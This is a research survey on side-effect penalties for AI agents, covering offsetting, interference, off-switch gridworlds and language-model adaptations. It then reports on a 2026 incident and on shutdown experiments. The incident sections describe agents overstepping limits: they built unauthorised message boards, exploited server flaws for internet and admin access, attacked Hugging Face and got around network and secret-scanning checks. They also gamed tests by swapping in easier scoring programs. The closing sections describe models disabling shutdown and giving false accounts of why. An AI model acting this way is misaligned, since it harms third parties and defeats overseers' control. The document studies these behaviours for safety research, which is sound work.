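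*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility, which measures side effects by how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed. Those goals can be random. In the paper's tests, five random reward functions were enough to steer an agent away from side effects that nobody had described to it.

Relative reachability and attainable utility each have a version that counts only losses and a version that also counts gains. The formulas above show the losses-only version of relative reachability and the version of attainable utility that counts both.

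### Taking the sushi and breaking the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. For each combination, they used the value of β that worked best. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it did the unsafe thing.

In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it moves the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, because it had no reason to touch the dish and usually didn't.

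With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0. The world can't return to its starting state once the person has eaten the sushi, so the agent could avoid a penalty only by taking the food away, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. Scores were close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. Unreachability caused no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because its penalty was already at the maximum.

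In the vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Under the inaction baseline, the vase breaks because nobody else would have rescued it, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. With discounted relative reachability, the agents scored 0. They took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, which is called offsetting.

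Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step and 17 steps remain after the rescue. An agent with 50 points loses 34 and ends with 16 if it leaves the vase safe. If it gets the vase broken within two steps, it loses only 4 and ends with 46.

| Environment and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability or attainable utility | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
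| Vase: discounted relative reachability | High | 0 | High |
| Vase: undiscounted relative reachability, losses only | High | High | High |
| Box: relative reachability or attainable utility | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Box: unreachability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Offsetting disappeared in the undiscounted, losses-only version because taking the vase off the belt removes no options. The agent can always put it back, so there is no penalty to escape. In the box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way and should avoid jamming it in a corner. Both moves are irreversible, so unreachability gives them the same penalty.

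The vase result is the closest of these to restoration. The agent brings back a harm it had prevented, and does so only because of the penalty. But no person repairs anything in this environment, and the vase would have broken without the agent. In a restoration test, the agent causes the harm, so the inaction baseline doesn't include it.

### Disabling an off switch

Turner and colleagues designed another environment with an off switch. Unless the agent disables the switch within two steps, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal. They want the agent to leave the switch alone and forgo the reward.

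Krakovna and colleagues found that, under the inaction baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the measure counted only losses, and left it alone if the measure also counted gains. An agent that does nothing ends up switched off, with almost no options. An agent that disables the switch has more options than that, so it gets no penalty when only losses count.

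Turner and colleagues count gains so that an agent is penalized for avoiding a correction, for example by hiding in the factory where it works. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, adds that such a penalty discourages an agent from amassing power. But an agent can then be penalized for making things better as well as worse.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, combines this choice with the stepwise baseline. The reward for taking action a in state s is

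R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Here ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is the most reward of kind i that the agent can expect after an action, and λ plays the role of β. They changed one design choice at a time and recorded whether the agent still behaved well:

| Version | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids offsetting | Avoids interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, with look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
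| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| No look-ahead | No | Yes | Yes |

With the starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The weight on the penalty probably explains the difference. Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.67 and report that their agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1. Krakovna and colleagues, who scaled the penalty differently, picked the best of eight weights from 0.1 to 300. They have no stepwise results for the switch because their way of calculating the stepwise penalty did not work in this environment.

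### A vase behind a guard rail

None of these environments shows what happens after a person repairs a harm, but the definitions allow a prediction, which the invented example below works out.

An agent crossing a room knocks over a vase without breaking it. A person stands the vase back up and puts a guard rail in front of it. Two features are tracked: whether the vase is standing and whether there is a rail. The deviation is the number of these features that differ from the baseline.

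At the start, the vase was standing and there was no rail. The room would still look that way if the agent had never acted, because the person added the rail only after the vase fell. The rail therefore counts as the agent's impact under both the starting-state and inaction baselines. The stepwise baseline is the room as the person left it, including the rail.

| What the agent does next | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
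|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Removes the rail | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Knocks over the vase, leaving the rail | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Removes the rail and knocks over the vase | 1 | 1 | 2 |

All three baselines still penalise knocking over this vase again, which adds 1 to the deviation with or without the rail. But under the starting-state and inaction baselines, removing the rail lowers the agent's penalty by the same amount at every remaining step. The agent then faces the same choice as before its first mistake, without the rail that the person added to protect the vase. Under the stepwise baseline, removing the rail adds a penalty of 1. Turner and colleagues intended the stepwise baseline to allow for the way people respond to an agent, and a repair is one such response.

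The starting-state and inaction baselines give the same numbers here only because the person installed the rail in response to the agent's mistake. If the person had planned to install it anyway, the rail would be part of the inaction baseline, and removing it would raise the penalty under that baseline too.

A penalty can even favour bringing the harm back if the agent can't remove a person's additions without also undoing the repair. Suppose the engineer restarts the backups and also adds an alert, a lock on the schedule and a second nightly copy. The agent can load only one saved configuration, from the first evening, when the backups were off. Under the starting-state and inaction baselines, leaving the repair alone gives a deviation of 3, one for each addition. Loading the saved configuration removes the additions but stops the backups, which gives a deviation of 1. The agent would therefore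 lower its penalty by bringing the harm back, even if it had no other reason to want the backups off. Under the stepwise baseline, the same action would raise the deviation from 0 to 4.

If the engineer had only restarted the schedule, the backups would match all three baselines and the penalty would give the agent no reason to stop them. The incentive to undo a repair comes from whatever a person adds while making it.

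The strength of the incentive to remove the rail also depends on how the penalty measures deviation. Under undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses, a rail that the agent can remove takes away no options, so leaving it in place adds no penalty. With discounting, leaving it adds a small penalty because some places take longer to reach.

### What the stepwise baseline gives up

The stepwise baseline discourages the agent from undoing a person's repair, but it gives the agent no reason to repair anything itself. If nobody picks up the vase, the fallen vase becomes part of the baseline one step later. In the feature count, the agent would then get a penalty of 1 for standing it up and none for leaving it on the floor. Under the other two baselines, standing it up would reduce the deviation from 1 to 0.

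Comparing one step at a time can also miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. If the only other goal is staying switched on, worth 1 point a step, then with their discount of 0.996, disabling the off switch now is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. To correct this, they predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. Krakovna and colleagues call these predictions inaction rollouts.

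Rollouts help an agent foresee a delayed harm, but they don't give it a reason to prevent the harm later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that must leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, its penalty is measured against doing nothing from then on, and the vase would break in that case, so it has no incentive to close the door. Likewise, an agent that suspended the backups for one batch would be penalized when it suspended them and have no reason to restart them afterwards.

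The paper's alternative rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't later put flowers in that vase. To avoid interference, the agent gets credit only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start. In a predictable world, the credit for a future task is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ, where n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state and m is the number from the inaction baseline.

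In the sushi environment, an agent that used exact calculations never interfered with this baseline and interfered once per episode without it. An approximate version that used a neural network interfered 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 without it. On the largest puzzle, the approximate version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

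This method compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. That gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it may also give it a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is good when it undoes a side effect but bad when it undoes the task. They suggest rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is safe, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

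That fix would not protect the guard rail, because the rail isn't part of the task. The paper also proves that, in a predictable world, no policy earns more future-task reward than doing nothing from the start. But this result has little bearing on an agent that has already knocked over the vase. Suppose a future task takes three steps without the rail and five with it. With γ = 0.99, the rail reduces the credit for that task from about 0.970 to 0.951, and the agent could recover the difference by removing the rail.

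Calculating the inaction baseline is also difficult outside a simulation. Someone would have to work out what a company's staff would have done all week if the agent had never run. The stepwise baseline requires predicting the effect of skipping only one action, but doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. An agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

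### Penalties for language-model agents

Computing relative reachability exactly requires the distance between every pair of states, and nobody can list all the states of a company's servers. Recent work on simulated agents, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), still uses the stepwise baseline. Researchers have had to change more of the method for language-model agents.

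The closest adaptation is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which replaces the other goals in attainable utility preservation with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models. The agent considers several actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Each overseer scores every action. An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful choice and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target.

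They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for ethical violations. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference within the variation between runs. Violation rates also stayed close to the targets in a coding experiment in which some agents were told to insert security flaws.

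This comparison starts from the current state, so it already includes a person's repair, as the stepwise baseline does. Whether an agent is penalized for removing a guard rail depends on whether the overseers score that action differently from doing nothing. Overman and Bayati caution that their method controls an average rate and is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The method also assumes that the baseline action is harmless. The MACHIAVELLI games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline.

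*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the impact penalty a smaller role. Its agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The fourth goal is a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs about the world. Nayebi proves that this agent's best policy in a simplified off-switch game is to wait for the human's decision. The agent's obedience doesn't depend on the impact penalty, because deference ranks above it.

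Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that most research on language-model agents has measured side effects instead of penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and counted changes the user had not authorised. The agents made such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

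That benchmark uses a list of authorised changes instead of a baseline. Under such a rule, removing a guard rail is a violation unless someone has authorised it, regardless of what the room would have looked like without the agent. But someone has to write the list for each task, and impact measures were meant to avoid that work.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to use tools that declare what each action does, such as whether anyone can correct it later. Training on good examples raised one model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. Further training against bad actions added nothing. That training did not use an impact measure, but the result gives some reason to doubt that penalising bad actions always improves on training with good examples.

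In these experiments, no person reverses a side effect and then lets the agent continue, so it remains untested whether such penalties would lead a language-model agent to undo a repair.

### Preventing a harm and finding its cause

An impact measure is meant to prevent harm whatever the agent's reason for causing it, while a restoration test is meant to find that reason. An agent with a strong penalty may leave the backups on even though it still has a use for the disk space. If the space is worth 3 points to the agent and the penalty for stopping the backups is 5, it will leave them on. If the penalty falls to 2, it will stop them again, although its reason for wanting them off has not changed.

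Experimenters should therefore check whether an agent has such a penalty before interpreting its response to a repair. Overman and Bayati's penalty applies when the agent chooses an action, so experimenters could set its weight to zero and restart the agent from the same saved state. If the agent stops the backups only when the penalty is off, it had another reason to stop them and the penalty was preventing it. If it removes the engineer's alert only when the penalty is on, the penalty is the likely cause.

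This is harder when developers have used the penalty in training, because it has then shaped how the agent behaves. Experimenters would need a second agent trained the same way but without the penalty, and would need to run the restoration test on both.

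## What happened when people undid or stopped agents' work in real systems?

In early July 2026, engineers at OpenAI removed a message board that the company's agents had set up without permission. Within three days, agents set up another. This is a rare documented case in which people undid agents' work in a real system and the same outcome returned. However, it wasn't designed as an experiment, and too much changed between the two boards for a clean comparison.

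### How the first board began

The agents were working on training tasks and on tests of how well they could break into software. OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Each agent had its own sealed environment, and agents on separate tasks had no approved way to contact each other, but they shared an internal server from which they could install software packages.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent discovered on May 12 that a file it needed for its task was missing. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server asking for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The agents posted the notes using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they didn't need to break into the server to do so. However, agents did exploit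 flaws in the server to reach the internet, by May 26, and to gain administrator access, on June 26.

The board was a side effect, since no task called for it, and the harm came from how agents used it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the board that replaced the first one. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, many of them about how to cheat on the tests. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the 700 were trying to find out how the scoring worked.

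### What the engineers removed

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic took the package server down. Engineers investigating the outage found that agents had gained administrator access. On July 5, the engineers took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and early on July 6 they brought up a rebuilt server with new restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

| What the agents had | What engineers did on July 5 and 6 | When it came back |
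|---|---|---|
| Message board | Started the rebuilt server empty, which erased the old messages | July 8, using a different feature of the server |
| Internet access | Restricted the requests that agents could make | July 8, just after midnight UTC |
| Administrator access | Revoked the credentials and blocked the flaw | July 13, through a different flaw |

The restrictions held at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, and no attempt succeeded until almost two days after the rebuilt server went live.

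Accounts differ on whether anyone meant to remove the board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, says the company found the messages and revoked the agents' ability to post them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, also lists the deletion of the messages, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff. But in its later report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or how much the messages mattered.

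These accounts may be compatible. OpenAI told METR that switching to a fresh server had erased all the messages, which would have happened whether or not anyone meant to remove them. Some staff already knew about the board. A team had seen an agent using it in late May, and on June 27 responders traced suspicious network activity to agents communicating through the server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

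If the engineers were trying to remove an intruder's administrator access rather than get rid of the board, they had less reason to look for every way an agent could leave a message. According to METR, agents could post on the new board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so the engineers had erased the messages without removing the agents' ability to leave new ones.

### Did the agents restore the board?

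The agents that built the second board started their tasks after the engineers had rebuilt the server, so they had not lost anything themselves. They resemble agents in the arm of a restoration test in which the outcome never happened.

The agents' training complicates the comparison. OpenAI says the agents that built the second board had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Willison dates the start of this training to June 11 and notes that the model could benefit from messages left by earlier models. If the program and its training process together count as the agent, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, then the agent that used the first board also built the second, although it may never have detected that the first was gone.

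A habit learned in training could therefore explain the new board. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from its training runs and found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels and training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this probably made using the package server as a message board more obvious to the agents during testing. Cleaning the server could not have removed such a habit, because it would be part of the model.

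The agents may also have invented the board from scratch. METR followed the agent that founded the main board on July 8. The agent searched the server for code or other information that might help with its task. While searching, it noticed that it could create entries on the server and made a few to test the limits. About seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and realised that many other agents were using the same server, so it posted a request for ideas. The reasoning METR quotes from this agent doesn't mention a board from before the clean-up.

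Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours before that request, using another feature of the server. The founder of the main board did not know about it. If agents can start two boards separately in one day, they probably don't need to remember an earlier board to think of making one. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise several kinds of boards since at least May. Similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

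If agents in this situation often create a board even when they never had one, the new board is weak evidence of how they respond to losing one. But no one has measured this never-happened rate for a model that trained without a board. METR's investigators could not run the model that did most of the work, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

### A means of passing impossible tests

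There is stronger evidence that the agents used the board as a means to an end. The test set contained 898 tasks, and no model had answered 198 of them correctly despite many attempts. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

If agents discussed 100 different tasks, for example, 93 would have come from the 198 unsolved tasks and seven from the other 700. That would be 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the others. This resembles the need-removed arm of a restoration test, since agents that could solve their tasks had less use for outside help. But the comparison isn't controlled. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, so those with impossible tasks may just have had more time to find it.

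Some agents also had a reason to use the board that did not depend on their own task. METR had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels could overlap, and METR did not check them closely. Still, many agents shared discoveries that could not help them, and some knowingly ruined their own chances of success. One agent agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, because the result might help the others.

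OpenAI attributes the unauthorised collaboration partly to training that gave agents an official collaboration tool and rewarded them for cooperating. An agent that learned to value cooperation for its own sake might build a board even when it could finish its task alone. The figures on unsolved tasks suggest this was not the main reason, but they don't rule it out.

### Did the agents know about the clean-up?

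METR's report does not describe any agent that knew engineers had erased the first board. This would be more informative if the investigators had been looking for such knowledge and had seen more of the period before the clean-up. Two METR staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and their evidence had several limits:

- They saw only one transcript from before the clean-up. It showed an agent finding an earlier board and, apparently, discussing instructions from another agent.
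- They read about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from agents that had interacted with the main July board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the investigators could not tell how many had the chance to start a board and didn't.
- They used AI systems to run 12 searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. None of the searches was for knowledge of the clean-up.
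- How the behaviour arose in training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.
- The volume of material forced them to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

An agent could also act on something it learned in training without mentioning it, so reading more transcripts from July would not settle whether that happened.

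There is little evidence that agents prepared for another clean-up. One agent considered keeping a method off the board in case wide use of it led to a "service patch". The agent may have been worried that people would respond, but METR found the phrase hard to interpret. When agents discussed avoiding detection, they mostly meant detection by automated checks, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

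The agents protected some of their shared work against loss. Several were trying to replace a program in the tests with an easier version, which they kept on the package server. Two agents agreed to keep checking a modified version and to restore it if it disappeared or changed. In a separate case, one of these files disappeared and the agent responsible for it did not respond. Another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown so that others could object, and uploaded the copy when nobody did.

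These agents met Powers's test for controlling whether the file was present, because they monitored it and acted when it was missing. This is the clearest restoring behaviour in the incident. But METR does not report that a person had removed the file, and it understood the first arrangement as protection against the agents crashing or reaching the end of their runs. The agents might have done the same if an engineer had deleted the file, particularly if they could not tell a deletion from a crash.

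### When Hugging Face shut the agents out

The closest match to a mid-task reversal came on July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents off from its systems. It also contacted Modal, a cloud computing company, to get the agents shut out of a Modal customer's system they had hacked and were using as a base. Some of them were still running, so they could notice they had lost access and respond.

METR describes three of the agents' reactions. One agent found that a token for a code-hosting site had expired. It considered making a new one, apparently lacked the access to do so, and decided to wait. Another received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and also decided to wait. A third concluded that its Hugging Face credential was no longer valid and told the board that this line of work was dead.

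In METR's account, none of the three agents regained access, and none mentioned that a person might have shut it out on purpose. The second agent mistook a repair for a fault, which is one of the innocent causes described in section 4. This led it to wait, but an agent that expected to be able to fix the fault might have looked for another way in.

Three reactions are too few to show how the agents generally responded. Many agents, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped running around 01:30 UTC on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. The period METR investigated also ended on July 13. The remaining agents may have wanted to continue but lacked the skill, budget or help to get back in.

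### Refusals by software and by other agents

Agents often looked for ways past automatic refusals. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls denied one agent internet access, and the agent found a way around them. In another case, an automatic check at Hugging Face rejected an agent's upload because it contained a password-like secret. The agent reasoned about how to disguise the secret so that the upload would pass. Both refusals blocked an action before it took effect, so neither reversed an outcome.

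An objection from another agent could work better. One agent found that it could send email from the Modal system and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, but it first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Their restraint was selective, since both agents were using a system that others had broken into. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and went ahead when none arrived.

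The agents attacked Hugging Face even though they knew this was outside their task. METR found many that said so in their reasoning, and their instructions had told them to use only one specified vulnerability to solve each task. A few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, but over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it.

That is different from ignoring a person who steps in during the task. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes anyone telling a running agent to stop or explaining to one why it had lost access. In the terms of section 3, every reversal in the incident was silent. On June 27, responders knew which test the suspicious activity came from and could have stopped it, but let it continue. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether a plain instruction would have kept the agents off the board.

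Some evidence suggests that instructions matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

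### A second clean-up

On July 19, agents running a different internal model gained administrator access to the package server again. They used key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server to create new credentials. OpenAI had not yet discovered the July 13 break-in, so nobody had reversed that access, and the new access was not a restoration. But the incident shows how one agent can bring back harm that it had no part in causing. If engineers had removed the first agents' accounts but missed the leftover files, an observer might have mistaken the new agents' access for persistence by the old ones.

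An alert about the activity on July 19 led OpenAI to a much broader clean-up. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked the test itself and later cut the agents' environments off from the package server entirely. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, but it found one more version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

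OpenAI does not report that the board came back after the second clean-up. It removed the agents as well as their work, whereas the first had removed only the work and some of the ways of doing it. That was the safer choice for the company, but it means we can't tell from the board's absence since then whether those agents would have built another one.

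## What do shutdown experiments show about why agents resist being stopped?

Nobody told the agents that attacked Hugging Face to stop, but shutdown experiments do test how agents respond to being stopped. In these experiments, an agent learns partway through a task that its computer is about to shut down, and researchers record what it does. Some models have disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working. The evidence suggests they did so mainly to finish the task.

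### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. A model complied if it let the shutdown happen and left the remaining problems unsolved, and resisted if it disabled the shutdown mechanism.

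When the prompt did not say how to respond to a shutdown, eight of the thirteen models interfered at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. When the prompt told them to allow it, six still did. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosopher's critique of arguments that AI will be hard to switch off, gives rates of 88% to 95% for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 without an instruction. Telling them in the user's message to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 responded much less, as these figures from ScienceAlert and Thorstad show:

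| Instruction to Grok 4 | Resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The last row is surprising because developers train models to rank the operator's instructions in the system prompt above the user's. Yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. In an earlier report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), some models claimed to have ignored the user's instruction because the operator's ranked higher. That is probably not the real reason, since models resisted more often when the instruction came from the operator, and the cause remains unknown.

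Accounts of the study disagree on some rates. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, says that Grok 4 resisted 89% of the time even with clarified instructions, and that some models resisted 2% to 48% of the time with the strongest wording. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* says stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate to 97%, whereas ScienceAlert says the system prompt did. These differences may be due to where the instruction was placed, since Thorstad's figures appear to come from the user's message.

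### Three explanations

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and each predicts what should reduce the resistance:

- A drive to finish the task. Shutting down would leave problems unsolved, so the model treats the shutdown as an obstacle. It should stop resisting once the work is done.
- Unclear priority between instructions. The user wants the problems solved and the shutdown allowed, and the model can't do both. It should stop resisting once the user says which comes first.
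- Self-preservation. The model prefers to keep running. It should resist even after the work is done, and more strongly if the shutdown is permanent.

The first two are compatible. Unclear priority matters only if something competes with the shutdown, and in this experiment the task does.

Palisade favours the first explanation. Its spokesperson, Petr Lebedev, told ScienceAlert that a robot sent for coffee will look both ways before crossing the road because it can't deliver the coffee if a car hits it, not because it wants to survive. The agent in section 6's off-switch gridworld had the same kind of reason to disable its switch. Lebedev also suspects that reinforcement learning contributes, since it rewards models for solving problems and so may teach them to get around obstacles.

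When Palisade asked models to explain their behavior, they often replied that they had needed to finish the task. But one claimed it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite. Such explanations are weak evidence of the cause, and changing the experiment is a better way to find it.

### Making the priority clear

In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a modified version of Palisade's environment. The model had to collect all its problems before submitting any answers, so if it allowed the shutdown, it would never submit any.

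Their scoring was stricter than Palisade's. A model complied only if its next action after the warning was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. If it looked around first and then allowed the shutdown, they still counted the run as non-compliant. Each version had 1,000 runs:

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| The user says to allow a shutdown | 84% |
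| The user says that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but someone will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs in each of the last three versions. The models could still resist occasionally, because by the Wilson interval from section 3, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true resistance rate of up to 0.4%.

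The last version is the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that wanted to keep running would still have a reason to resist after submitting its answers, but no model resisted. The result doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because finishing the task removes both the unfinished work and the conflict between instructions.

The third version also changed two things at once. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini how to comply because it sometimes did nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Their strict scoring counted doing nothing as non-compliance, so some of the remaining 16% may have come from confusion about how to comply rather than about priority.

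Another possible source of confusion is whether the shutdown notice is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning raised this question in 33% of its non-compliant runs without an instruction and 89% of those with the simple instruction. A model that interprets the notice this way may disable the shutdown in an attempt to do what the user wants.

Palisade had already answered the objection about unclear instructions by testing clearer ones. OpenAI's coding model codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when the prompt said to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". This result is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's view that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own prompts. So part of the disagreement is about which wording counts as clear.

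A small replication supports the DeepMind result for one model, o4-mini. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week BlueDot student project, used Palisade's code and scoring. With the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's study. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Palisade's early tests missed resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which obeyed the instruction every time but sometimes resisted in the larger study.

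Even if rewording the instructions stops the resistance completely, that doesn't show why the model resisted before. One reader argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that a model may work out that staying on would help it finish its task, but comply because it gives the explicit instruction more weight. On this view, the instruction blocks one result of the model's reasoning without changing the reasoning itself. Similarly, an agent told to leave the backups on might obey but delete old customer records to free disk space.

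### Telling a model that it will never run again

Palisade tested for self-preservation by telling models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. In the 2025 report, every model that received this warning resisted substantially more often. *AI safety at the frontier* describes the effect in the later, larger study as modest but consistent.

A survival drive would explain the increase, but so would the model playing a character who faces death, as in many stories in its training data. Palisade also thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. The warning might also give a model more reason to finish the task before shutdown, because a model that never runs again can't return to it.

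A reader of the 2025 report tried to test whether models resist shutdown to finish their task or to survive. Reasoning models are trained partly on tasks that a program scores automatically, and the reader suspected that they were still acting as if they were being scored. The reader's new prompt said that the model would earn points for the task until it received a shutdown notice, and after that only for shutting down. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs each, and codex-mini resisted once. When the prompt also included a line about never running again, o4-mini resisted twice in 100 runs and the other two models never did.

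If survival strongly influenced these models' behavior, offering them points for shutting down should not have worked. But the reader had refined the prompt on two of the models, so the low rates may partly reflect that tuning. Together with the DeepMind "wiped and replaced" result, the retest suggests that a threat to the model has little added effect once the instructions make clear what it should do about its task.

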